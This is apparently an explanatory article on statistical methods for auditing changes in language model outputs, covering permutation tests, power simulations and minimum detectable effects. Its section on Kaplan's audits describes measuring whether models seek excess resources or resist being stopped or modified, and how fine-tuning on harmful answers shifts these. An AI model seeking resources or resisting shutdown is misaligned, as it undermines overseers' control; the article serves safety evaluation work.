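Rauba and colleagues call P<sub>0</sub> the null distribution, which is confusing because the p-value comes instead from the distribution of the shuffled values of ω.

The test assumes *exchangeability*, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, all 2k answers come from the same output distribution and every assignment of the labels "baseline" and "perturbed" is equally likely. Apart from ties, the real ω is then equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled values, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. The assumption fails if the two groups differ in something other than the prompt. For example, an auditor who collects all the baseline answers on a Sunday and all the perturbed ones on a Monday, when the servers are busier, may detect an effect of server load instead of the prompt. Alternating between the two prompts avoids this. The answers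 must also be independent of each other, so if a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the auditor needs to use a fresh account or clear its memory for each request.

The 1 in the numerator stands for the real split, which is itself one of the possible splits. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) examines the false alarms produced by genetics software that leaves out this 1 and reports count / B. With 99 shuffles, this fraction is zero in 1% of tests where nothing has changed, so a researcher who demanded a p-value below 0.001 would get ten times as many false alarms as intended. With the added 1s, the smallest possible p-value after 99 shuffles is 0.01. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact when all the shuffles differ from each other and from the real split. DBPA draws its shuffles at random and may repeat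 some. Repeats make the p-value slightly too high on average, which doesn't increase false alarms.

An auditor could also estimate the null distribution by generating new answers for each repetition. With 20 answers per prompt and 1,000 repetitions, that would take 40,000 answers, whereas the shuffle reuses the original 40. The embeddings cost little by comparison. At OpenAI's January 2025 prices, embedding 100 million tokens cost $2 to $13, depending on the embedding model.

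### A test small enough to do by hand

Suppose an auditor asks a model three times what to do about a headache, and it recommends a painkiller each time (A). The auditor then puts "Act as a comedian" before the question and asks three more times. The model jokes about hangovers twice (B) and refuses to answer once (C). For simplicity, two answers count as similar only if they have the same letter. All three pairs in P<sub>0</sub> are then similar and all nine pairs in P<sub>1</sub> are dissimilar, so ω is 1 bit, the maximum.

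There are 20 ways to choose three of the six answers as the baseline:

| Answers chosen as baseline | Number of splits | Similar pairs in P<sub>0</sub> | Similar pairs in P<sub>1</sub> | ω (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A (the real split) | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 |
| A, A, B | 6 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 9 | 0.00 |
| A, A, C | 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 0.01 |
| A, B, B | 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 0.01 |
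| A, B, C | 6 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 9 | 0.19 |
| B, B, C | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 9 | 0.19 |

Only the real split reaches an ω of 1, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Declaring a change requires a p-value below 0.05, so the auditor cannot declare one even though the two sets of answers have nothing in common. No set of six answers could give a lower p-value. If the model had made the same joke all three times, the p-value would have been 2/20, or 0.10, because the split with the three jokes as the baseline would also have had an ω of 1.

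Four answers per prompt give 70 possible splits, so the p-value can be as low as 0.014, and five give 252 splits. For very small samples, the auditor should go through every split, as in the table, because a p-value from random shuffles would vary around 0.05 and could fall just below it by chance.

### Why the similarities must stay together

Pooling and shuffling the similarities instead of the answers would overstate the evidence. The example has 12 similarities, three from similar pairs and nine from dissimilar pairs, and there are 220 ways to choose which three go into P<sub>0</sub>. Only one of these puts all the similar pairs there, so this shuffle would give a p-value of 1/220, or about 0.005, from only six answers.

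The error is treating the similarities as independent observations. Each baseline answer is in many pairs, so one odd answer lowers many similarities at once. Suppose an unchanged model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the auditor draws 50 answers for each prompt. These 100 answers produce 3,725 similarities. If the baseline happens to contain a few more As than the other group, the similarities of hundreds of pairs shift together, which would be nearly impossible if the pairs were independent. Shuffling the similarities would give a false positive at the 0.05 level in roughly half of such audits, ten times as often as it should.

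Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) claimed in their preprint, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, that their test needs only "exchangeability in the similarity space". They described permuting P<sub>0</sub> and P<sub>1</sub>, although an appendix described pooling the answers. In the ICML version, they shuffle the answers and explain that the similarities are correlated.

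### Eight roles and nine models

The main experiment tests whether telling a model to play a role changes its answer to a healthcare question. Rauba and colleagues put "Act as" and one of eight roles in front of the question. They expected the four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and the other four, which include a reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, to change them. The table gives ω for each role and model, with p-values below 0.05 in bold.

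| Model | Doctor | Nurse | Medical practitioner | Medical supervisor | Comedian | Robot from the future | NeurIPS reviewer | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | **0.32** | 0.15 | **0.28** | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 | **0.26** | **0.28** | **0.33** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | **0.36** | **0.31** | **0.30** | 0.19 |
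| GPT-2 | 0.20 | **0.30** | **0.33** | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.17 | **0.27** |
| Gemma 2 9B | **0.41** | **0.24** | **0.30** | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SmolLM 135M | 0.14 | 0.13 | **0.29** | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | **0.28** |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| MagicPrompt | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | **0.31** | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | **0.37** |

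The results for the two large models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, mostly fit the expectation. None of the eight combinations with a medical role was significant, and five of the eight with another role were. In the seven smaller models, 7 of 28 medical combinations and 6 of 28 others were significant, so the kind of role made no visible difference overall. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with no significant results for medical roles and three for the others, a clearer separation than GPT-4's.

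Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, because their answers vary more with roles that should not matter. Gemma 2 and GPT-2 fit this conclusion, accounting for five of the seven significant medical results in the table, but Phi-3 mini and MagicPrompt had no significant result for any role. MagicPrompt is a small model trained to write prompts for an image generator, so its stability under "Act as a doctor" is not evidence that it gives reliable medical advice. A model can pass this test because it ignores the instruction, or because its answers vary so much that the test can't detect a real effect.

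The expectation itself is also questionable. A model told to be a nurse may reasonably answer a little differently from one told nothing, and a large enough sample would detect the difference. The paper gives neither the number of answers per prompt nor the number of shuffles, though some of its p-values are below 0.001, which requires at least 1,000 shuffles. The conclusions for the medical roles also depend on the choice of embedding model.

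### What an ω of 0.2 means

The 54 non-significant values in the table average 0.20 and range from 0.12 to 0.28. A reader who expects an unchanged model to have a value of zero would conclude that every role changed every model.

Chance alone pushes ω above zero, as it does any small-sample estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The effect is larger than it would be with the same number of independent similarities, because the similarities are correlated.

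The size of this bias depends on the model and the prompt. Under the role of NeurIPS reviewer, ω was 0.28 for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, but the p-value was below 0.01 for GPT-4, between 0.01 and 0.05 for GPT-3.5, and above 0.05 for Mistral. Under the role of nurse, an ω of only 0.24 was significant for Gemma 2. The shuffled values of ω must have been higher for Mistral than for the others. Before ranking models by how much they changed, an auditor should at least correct each model's ω by subtracting its average shuffled ω, which the permutation test has already produced.

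ω also has no sign. Suppose a model that answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time starts to answer A every time. Two baseline answers match 68% of the time, but a baseline answer matches a new one 80% of the time. The new answers resemble the old ones more than the old ones resemble each other, and ω is positive all the same. Reporting the averages of P<sub>0</sub> and P<sub>1</sub> next to ω would make such cases visible.

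### Longer prompts and paraphrases

In a further experiment, Rauba and colleagues repeated the role test with prompts of 100 to 900 tokens. At lengths up to 700 tokens, 18 of 28 results for the non-medical roles and 4 of 28 for the medical roles were significant. At 800 and 900 tokens, none of the 16 results across both groups was significant, and every ω was between 0.17 and 0.25, similar to the non-significant values in the main experiment. The decline was uneven, with three of the four significant medical results occurring at 600 tokens, including the largest ω of the experiment, 0.45 for the medical practitioner.

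Rauba and colleagues suggest that longer contexts make a model's answers more consistent but less distinctive. A short instruction may also matter less in front of 900 tokens than in front of 100, or the test may have less power with long prompts. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but under any of them, an auditor who has tested a role on a short question should not assume that the result holds for a long patient record.

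The preprint contains an experiment on paraphrases that the ICML version leaves out. Rauba and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning. The answers changed significantly 5% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 15% for GPT-4, compared with 35% for SmolLM 135M and 45% for MagicPrompt. This experiment gives better evidence that small models are less robust than the role experiment does, because a paraphrase should not change the answer. The evidence is still weak, because the standard deviation for GPT-4 was 30 points, twice the rate itself, and GPT-2, at 18%, did better than the far more capable Llama 3.1 8B, at 25%.

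*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) uses a null hypothesis that covers a whole set of changes to the query that don't affect its meaning. This suits an auditor who considers all paraphrases equivalent and so has little reason to test each one against a single original wording.

### Comparing models with GPT-4

DBPA can also measure how far one model's answers are from another's. Rauba and colleagues took GPT-4's answers as the baseline and compared eight other models with it. The preprint gives the values of ω:

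| Model | ω | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| SmolLM 135M | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| MagicPrompt | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19 | 0.67 |

Rauba and colleagues interpret this as a measure of alignment between models and report that, at their sample size, only Llama and SmolLM differed significantly from GPT-4. Taken literally, the test could not distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-2, a 2019 model that cannot follow instructions, or from a generator of image prompts, although any reader could do so after a few answers.

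Part of the explanation is probably that the p-values are averages. By default, the experiments ran five times and reported the mean. Averaging pulls the result towards the middle, so the mean can't be read as a p-value. If GPT-2 answered like GPT-4, each run's p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of five independent runs would be as low as 0.10 about once in 4,000 times. For GPT-3.5's average of 0.24, the chance is about 2%. If the runs used separate answers, the results are therefore good evidence that both models differ from GPT-4. The same calculation gives 16% for MagicPrompt, so the test did fail to detect an obvious difference in that case.

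The published p-values are also identical to those in the preprint. The preprint's main text described shuffling the similarities, which the ICML paper calls invalid, so it is unclear which procedure produced the p-values.

### A change that leaves ω at zero

DBPA can miss a large change however many answers the auditor collects. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request half the time, and after an update it always complies. If the auditor compares answers only by whether they refuse or comply, two answers from the old model match half the time. An old answer and a new answer also match half the time, because the new model always complies and the old model complied half the time. P<sub>0</sub> and P<sub>1</sub> are therefore the same, and ω approaches zero as the number of answers grows.

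In a finite sample, ω is slightly above zero, and the permutation test may still give a significant result. With many answers, the test would detect this change at the 0.05 level in only about a fifth of audits, and collecting more answers would not raise that share.

This happens because DBPA never compares the new answers with each other. The new answers always match, so that comparison would make the change obvious. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) includes this comparison and equals 0.5 for the same change.

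The missing comparison matters because of a 1996 theorem by Maa, Pearl and Bartoszyński. Under certain conditions, two distributions are equal if and only if three sets of distances have the same distribution: those within the first sample, those within the second, and those between the two. *Extending Characterizations of Multivariate Laws via Distance Distributions* (Betken, Marjanovic and Proksch, 2025) restates the theorem and extends it to more kinds of distance. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) adds that it holds generally for discrete distributions, which include labels such as "refused" and "complied". DBPA compares only two of the three sets. A difference between them is enough to reject equality, as *A two-sample test based on averaged Wilcoxon rank sums over interpoint distances* (2024) points out, but agreement between them is not enough to establish it.

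How much DBPA misses depends on the baseline. When answers fall into two kinds, and the share of one kind moves from p to q, the share of matching pairs in P<sub>0</sub> exceeds that in P<sub>1</sub> by

(2p − 1)(p − q)

This difference is zero for every q when p = 0.5, and small when p is near 0.5. For example, if a model recommends a treatment 55% of the time before a change and always after it, the share of matching pairs rises by only 4.5 percentage points. The problem disappears when the baseline is far from 0.5. If compliance with harmful requests rises from 4% to 6%, the share of matching pairs falls by 1.8 points, almost as much as compliance rises. If there are more than two kinds of answer, all equally common at baseline and equally dissimilar, any redistribution among them leaves P<sub>0</sub> and P<sub>1</sub> equal. Real answers are rarely this regular, but an auditor would want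 to watch a model that is evenly divided over a borderline request.

An auditor can close the gap without collecting more answers by repeating the test with the new answers as the baseline. In the example, all the pairs in P<sub>0</sub> would then match, half the pairs in P<sub>1</sub> would match, and ω would be 0.31 bits. Two tests give two chances of a false alarm, so the auditor should halve the significance level for each.

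Other tests miss different changes. To audit models for ideological bias, *Don't Change My View* (2025) averages the embeddings in each group, takes the cosine similarity of the two averages, and shuffles the responses to each prompt to obtain a p-value. This test can detect a model going from complying half the time to complying always, because the average embedding moves. But if a model that always gave centrist answers began to give left-wing and right-wing ones equally often, the average might hardly move. DBPA would detect that change easily, because the old answers would resemble each other much more than the new ones.

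### Meaning or wording

Rauba and colleagues argue that, because people increasingly use language models to reason, the important question is whether the content of an answer has changed. To test a comparison of wording, they replaced the embeddings with BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures that count the words and phrases two texts share. With BLEU, ω rose to 0.65 for the comedian and 0.66 for the child, but the nurse result also became significant, with an ω of 0.40. They caution against using such measures, which they consider too sensitive to small changes in the text.

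The results are mixed. With BLEU, the other three medical roles had no significant effect and the comedian had a clearly significant one, whereas with embeddings the comedian had no significant effect on GPT-3.5. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, was the most conservative of the four measures, and only the child had a significant effect under it. A change in wording can also matter when the content stays the same, for instance to a company whose support chatbot gives the same advice but has become rude.

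To justify using embeddings, Rauba and colleagues assume that if people judge two pairs of answers to be equally similar, the embeddings in each pair will be equally far apart. That is a strong assumption for safety work. "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" share their subject and nearly all their words, so an embedding model may place them close together even though one could be an overdose. An auditor who worries about doses can replace the cosine with a function that extracts the dose from each answer and compares the numbers. The permutation test is valid with any similarity function that the auditor has fixed in advance.

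Rauba and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and ask for stronger empirical evidence, tests in other domains and clear guidelines for choosing embeddings and distance measures. They also leave open how a developer should use the results to make a model more robust. A significant ω shows that the answers have changed in meaning, but someone still has to read them to find out how.

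## How are power and false alarm rates estimated by simulation?

With the number of answers Rauba and colleagues collected, distribution-based perturbation analysis could not distinguish GPT-4 from a generator of image prompts. An auditor would prefer to know that a test is this weak before relying on it. A formula gives the power of a simple comparison of two rates, but no simple formula exists for a permutation test on a distance between texts. Auditors therefore run the whole audit many times on data where they already know the right answer, and count how often the test gets it wrong.

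### The recipe

1. Fix every detail of the audit, including the prompts, the number of replies per version, the score or distance, the test and the significance level.
2. Draw two sets of outputs from the unchanged system and test them as if an update had come between them.
3. Repeat step 2 with new outputs, R times in all. The share of runs in which the test declares a change is the estimated type I error rate.
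4. Plant a change of known size in one of the two sets, and again run the test R times. The share of runs in which it declares a change is the estimated power for that change.
5. Repeat step 4 with other sample sizes and other planted changes.

The results of step 5 form *power curves*, one for each size of change, which show how power rises with the number of outputs. Power means little if the type I error rate is too high, since a test that always declares a change has 100% power, so step 3 has to come first.

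For the change from 4% to 6%, each run of step 4 might draw 200 simulated replies with a 4% chance of compliance and 200 with a 6% chance. One run might produce 7 and 15 compliances, which gives a p-value of 0.08, so the audit misses the change. Another could produce 5 and 16, which gives a p-value of 0.01, so the audit correctly detects it. Over many runs, the standard two-sided test for a difference between two rates detects the change about 15% of the time.

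For this test, a formula based on the normal distribution gives roughly the same results as a long simulation. The table shows how often the test result is significant at the 0.05 level when the old model complies with 4% of requests.

| Requests per version | No change | Rise to 5% | Rise to 6% | Rise to 8% | Rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 8% | 15% | 39% | 84% |
| 500 | 5% | 12% | 31% | 76% | over 99% |
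| 1,000 | 5% | 19% | 54% | 97% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 33% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 67% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

An audit with 1,000 requests per version therefore detects the change from 4% to 6% only slightly more than half the time. Reaching 80% power, which many researchers treat as the minimum for a well-planned study, requires about 1,860 requests per version. A rise from 4% to 5% is half as large and requires about 6,700 per version for the same power.

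A permutation test gives different figures. The number of compliances is always a whole number, so the shuffled data can produce only a few different p-values, and often none lies just below 0.05. With 200 requests per version, the permutation test has a type I error rate of about 3% instead of 5%, and its power to detect the change from 4% to 6% is about 11% instead of 15%. It needs about 1,960 requests per version to reach 80% power. If an auditor takes the sample size from the formula but uses the permutation test, the audit will have slightly less power than planned, which a simulation with the actual test would show.

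All these rates apply to a single audit. An auditor who tests the same model every week will accumulate false alarms and needs a test designed for repeated use.

### The smallest change that an audit can detect

A set of power curves is awkward to report, so many researchers summarise it with the *minimum detectable effect*, which is the smallest true change that the audit would detect with a stated power, usually 80%, at a stated significance level. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it before running an evaluation, because it may show that the evaluation is not worth running.

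The *standard error* measures how much an estimated change varies from one audit to the next. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level detects a change when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, half the estimates would fall short. For 80% of them to pass the threshold, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. For a model that starts at 4% compliance, this is about 7.5 percentage points with 200 requests per version, 2.8 points with 1,000 and 1.2 points with 5,000. An audit can detect a smaller change, but with a probability below 80%.

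Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports minimum detectable effects of 2.5 to 23.3 percentage points for the listed comparisons in audits of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The audits used 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources than it needs and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified, with six paraphrases of each question, as well as 35 plainly harmful requests.

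Much of that range comes from how often the model gave the desired answer before any change. With its reasoning on, Qwen did so about 95% of the time on the questions about resources, so its answers varied little and the audit could detect a drop as small as about 3 points. Llama gave the desired answer only about 63% of the time, and the smallest drop the audit could detect with the same questions was 8 to 11 points. To detect a drop of 5 points in Llama, or in Qwen with its reasoning off, the audit would have needed 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

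With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 percentage points. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, Qwen refused 78.6% of them, down from 87.1%. Compliance therefore rose from about 13% to 21%, but Kaplan could not distinguish this increase from noise. A safety test of this size would have almost no chance of detecting a change from 4% to 6%.

The minimum detectable effect also depends on the chosen power. According to Kaplan, it is 1.16 times as large at 90% power as at the usual 80%, and 1.29 times as large at 95%. An auditor who considers a missed change worse than a false alarm might prefer one of these higher levels. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving the minimum detectable effect takes about four times as many questions.

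### How accurate is the simulation?

The rates from a simulation are themselves estimates. If the true rate is r and the auditor performs R runs, the standard error of the estimated rate is

√( r(1 − r) / R )

This is the usual standard error of a proportion, with runs in place of requests.

| Number of runs | Standard error for a rate of 5% | Standard error for a rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.4 points | 8.2 points |
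| 100 | 2.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

With 24 runs, an auditor can hardly tell a test with an acceptable false alarm rate from one whose rate is too high. A test with a true false alarm rate of 5% will raise no false alarms in 24 runs about 29% of the time, and a test with a true rate of 10% will do so about 8% of the time. A report of no false alarms should therefore state the number of runs.

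Kaplan compared 40 model configurations with themselves, asking each one every question twice. The two sets of answers differed significantly in 2 of 40 cases for the questions about resources, 1 of 40 for those about being stopped, and none of 40 for the harmful requests. Two false alarms in 40 is exactly 5%, but that count would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 15%. Pooling the three sets of questions gives 3 false alarms in 120 comparisons, which suggests a true rate between about 1% and 7% if the comparisons are independent.

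An auditor who simulates many situations can expect a few high false alarm rates by chance. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) checked each of nine tests in 2,046 situations without a real difference, with 200 runs for each. The standard error of each false alarm rate is about 1.5 points, so even a test with a true rate of exactly 5% would show a rate of 10% or more in a handful of the situations. The paper's plot marks how widely a perfect test's results would scatter.

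Extra runs take much more computation when a language model has to write the outputs than when a computer draws them from known probabilities. Estimating a single point on a power curve from 1,000 runs, with 1,860 replies per version in each, would take 3.7 million replies. The test can also be slow, since using 1,000 shuffles in each of 1,000 runs means calculating the test statistic a million times. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee and Ramdas, 2025) proposes a version of the maximum mean discrepancy that needs no shuffling. In large samples from an unchanged system, this statistic approximately follows a normal distribution, so the auditor can look up the threshold. In the paper's simulations, it had slightly less power than the permutation version but ran much faster.

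### Where the outputs come from

An auditor can get outputs for a simulation by drawing them from assumed probabilities, resampling stored outputs, or collecting new outputs from deliberately altered systems.

An auditor who simulates data from assumed probabilities knows the truth exactly and can generate as much data as the simulation needs. But the results apply to a real system only as far as it resembles the assumptions. For example, the power table above assumes that all the replies are independent, which would not be true of ten replies to each of a few hundred prompts.

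Simulated data can also end up in the results by mistake, as in the first version of Żatuchin's paper on the commercial Dice Roll Method. The analysis notebook loaded the real study data, but a later cell replaced it with synthetic data. The first version also quoted power values of 0.44 and 0.23 for five repetitions of a prompt, although no code in the project calculated them. The second version replaces these values with results from a new simulation, which gives a power of only 0.15 to 0.19 for five repetitions, even when the effect is large by the conventional labels for Cliff's delta. Reaching a power of 0.8 takes 15 to 25 repetitions. Several of the group's earlier studies used five.

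Stored outputs preserve the variety of real replies. Arawjo used both approaches, checking confidence intervals on synthetic scores and on random subsets of large sets of stored benchmark results. To plant a rise in the compliance rate from 4% to 6%, an auditor can draw from the stored scores and change each refusal to a compliance with a probability of about 2.1%. For a test on whole texts, the auditor can replace a random share of the replies with replies from another model. Both methods spread the change evenly over all prompts. A real update may affect only requests about one subject, and a test's power to detect such a change may be quite different.

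Stored outputs can also make a permutation test look more reliable than it is. Suppose an auditor splits one pool of stored outputs at random into halves, tests the halves against each other and repeats this 1,000 times. The test will declare a change in at most about 5% of the splits, whatever is wrong with the data, because random splitting is what the test assumes. Both halves contain about the same mix of busy and quiet periods on the servers, whereas in a real audit the load may differ before and after the update. For a meaningful check, the auditor has to collect the two baseline sets separately, as far apart in time as in the real audit and on different servers if the real audit would use them.

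Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, almost as much as the smallest drop the audit could supposedly detect.

Fresh outputs from altered systems are the most realistic data for these simulations and the most expensive to produce. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on 6,000 medical questions and answers, replacing between 1% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of desired answers to the questions about resources, relative to a model fine-tuned only on correct answers.

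| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The auditor can control how much harmful training a model receives, but not how much the model changes as a result. A model fine-tuned on 75% harmful answers changed by 30 points with its reasoning off and by an undetectable amount with its reasoning on. An auditor checking whether the test can detect that level of harmful training would therefore get opposite answers in the two settings.

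One altered system also provides only one detection or one miss, whereas power is a rate. Kaplan therefore calculated the minimum detectable effects from standard errors instead of counting detections. To estimate power directly, an auditor would need to collect outputs from the altered system many times. To draw a conclusion about a type of training rather than one particular model, the auditor would also need to repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. Kaplan did this for three fine-tunes, and the results agreed within their margins of error.

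### Many replies to a few prompts

If the conclusion is about a fixed list of prompts, the auditor can keep those prompts in every simulated run and redraw only the replies, which are independent given the prompt. If it is about harmful requests in general, the auditor must also redraw the prompts in each run, as for a bootstrap interval.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for benchmarks. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Margins of error are larger for generalized accuracy, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

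Drawing several replies to each prompt costs power because the replies resemble each other. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho), is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if the model is equally likely to comply with every prompt, and 1 if it always complies with some and always refuses the rest. With r replies to each prompt, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be with the same number of independent replies by a factor called the *design effect*:

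1 + (r − 1)ρ

Miller reports results for an Anthropic model on MGSM, a benchmark of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 1.88 times as large when the calculation grouped the translations of each question as when it treated all 2,500 items as independent. Squaring this ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

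Suppose an auditor sends 1,860 requests to each version, which gives 80% power to detect a change from 4% to 6% if the replies are all independent. If those requests are 186 prompts sent ten times each, and the correlation ρ between replies to the same prompt is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 1,860 replies then carry as much information as about 338 independent ones, and the power falls to 22%.

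Sending both versions the same prompts recovers much of this loss. A prompt that the old model often complies with is usually one that the new model often complies with, so the difficulty of the prompt largely cancels out when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. If c is the correlation between the two versions' compliance rates across prompts, the design effect for the comparison becomes

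1 + (r − 1)ρ − rρc

| 1,860 requests per version, ρ = 0.5 | Design effect | Equivalent independent requests | Power for 4% to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 prompts × 10 replies, different prompts for each version | 5.5 | 338 | 22% |
| 186 prompts × 10 replies, same prompts, c = 0.5 | 3.0 | 620 | 37% |
| 186 prompts × 10 replies, same prompts, c = 0.9 | 1.0 | 1,860 | 80% |
| 1,860 prompts × 1 reply, different prompts for each version | 1.0 | 1,860 | 80% |
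| 1,860 prompts × 1 reply, same prompts, c = 0.9 | 0.55 | 3,382 | 97% |

Two versions of one model probably have a high c, unless the update changed which requests the model complies with. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it takes no extra requests. The last row also shows that adding new prompts helps more than repeating old ones. Repetition is still useful when good prompts are scarce or when the auditor wants to know which prompts the model now responds to differently.

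Having models answer each question repeatedly lowers the minimum detectable effect only up to a point. In Miller's worked example, an evaluation with 198 questions has a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points if each model answers each question once and 7.5 points if it answers ten times. By the same formula, the minimum could not fall below about 6.6 points even with unlimited answers, because the 198 questions are only a sample of all the questions that could have been asked.

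Ignoring the grouping can make the type I error rate much too high or too low. In the design with 186 different prompts for each version, a test that treats the 1,860 replies as independent would detect a change in about 40% of audits of an unchanged model. If both versions get the same prompts, the same mistake lowers the rate to below 1%. For a conclusion about the fixed prompts, the permutation test can solve the problem by shuffling replies between versions only within each prompt.

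That test can still mislead an auditor who wants to generalise beyond the prompts tested. Suppose an update makes the model more compliant on some requests and less on others, so that the average over all possible requests stays the same. With 186 prompts, ten replies each and a c of 0.9, a test that allows only for randomness in the replies would report a change in the average about 17% of the time. The average on those 186 prompts has changed, but another selection of prompts could show a change in the opposite direction. Comparing the baseline with itself on the same prompts would not reveal this problem, because an unchanged model doesn't become more compliant on some prompts and less on others. To estimate this false alarm rate, the auditor has to simulate changes that cancel out on average and draw new prompts in every run.

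### A power simulation for coding agents

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used a simulation that accounts for such grouping. Coding agents such as Claude Code read a configuration file of standing instructions at the start of each session. McMillan put one easily checked instruction in the file, telling the agent to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment, and ran 1,650 sessions. The experiments varied the file's length, the instruction's position, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the instruction.

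Each condition had 50 sessions, in which the agent worked on one of five programming tasks and wrote between one and about 25 functions. Functions from the same session are not independent, and compliance ranged from 45% on one task to 84% on another. The analysis therefore used a *mixed model*, a regression that gives every session and every task its own baseline rate. The power simulation started from the study's own data, added artificial shifts in compliance and applied the planned test.

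For a shift of 15 percentage points, the power was at least 98% for all four features of the files. For a shift of 10 points, it depended on the feature:

| Feature | Versions compared | Power for a 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting instruction | 2 | 99% |
| Position of the instruction | 5 | 99% |
| Number and arrangement of files | 3 | 82% |
| Length of the file | 4 | 70% |

McMillan attributes the low power for file length to the test comparing four lengths at once, which means it must allow for more chance differences. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the test for position compares five versions and has a power of 99%. Power also depends on which version the simulation shifts and how much the baseline data vary, so an auditor can't infer it from the number of sessions alone.

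None of the four features had a detectable effect. For file length, the agents followed the instruction 60.0% of the time with 25 lines, 65.2% with 100, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. The largest gap is 7.7 points, and this test would miss even a 10-point shift in about three out of ten experiments. The power simulation therefore gives little reason to rule out a 7.7-point gap, although a separate Bayesian analysis in the paper favours no effect. The conclusions for position and for contradicting instructions are stronger, at least for shifts of 10 points or more, but they also rest on only five tasks, a small sample of the work that programmers give to coding agents.

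### Tests that fail in small samples

Many common tests have their stated error rate only when the sample is large. They rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) investigated how many scores are enough. They chose 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, and checked how often the confidence intervals contained the true accuracy.

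With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so a test that rejects any value outside the interval would have a type I error rate of 7.5% instead of 5%. With fewer questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy even less often. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, but the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time.

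The problem is worse for rare behaviours. If a model's true compliance rate is 4% and the auditor sends 100 requests, the interval based on the central limit theorem contains 4% only about 91% of the time. Most of the misses happen when the model complies once or not at all. The interval then ends below 4%, which makes the model look safer than it is. The Wilson interval contains the true rate about 94% of the time.

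Miller recommends the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the design is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues agree for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for those with fewer than a few hundred. This matters for safety audits, which often use small sets of carefully written prompts. Grouping the replies by prompt does not solve the problem, because Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals with Miller's correction for grouped questions also failed in small samples.

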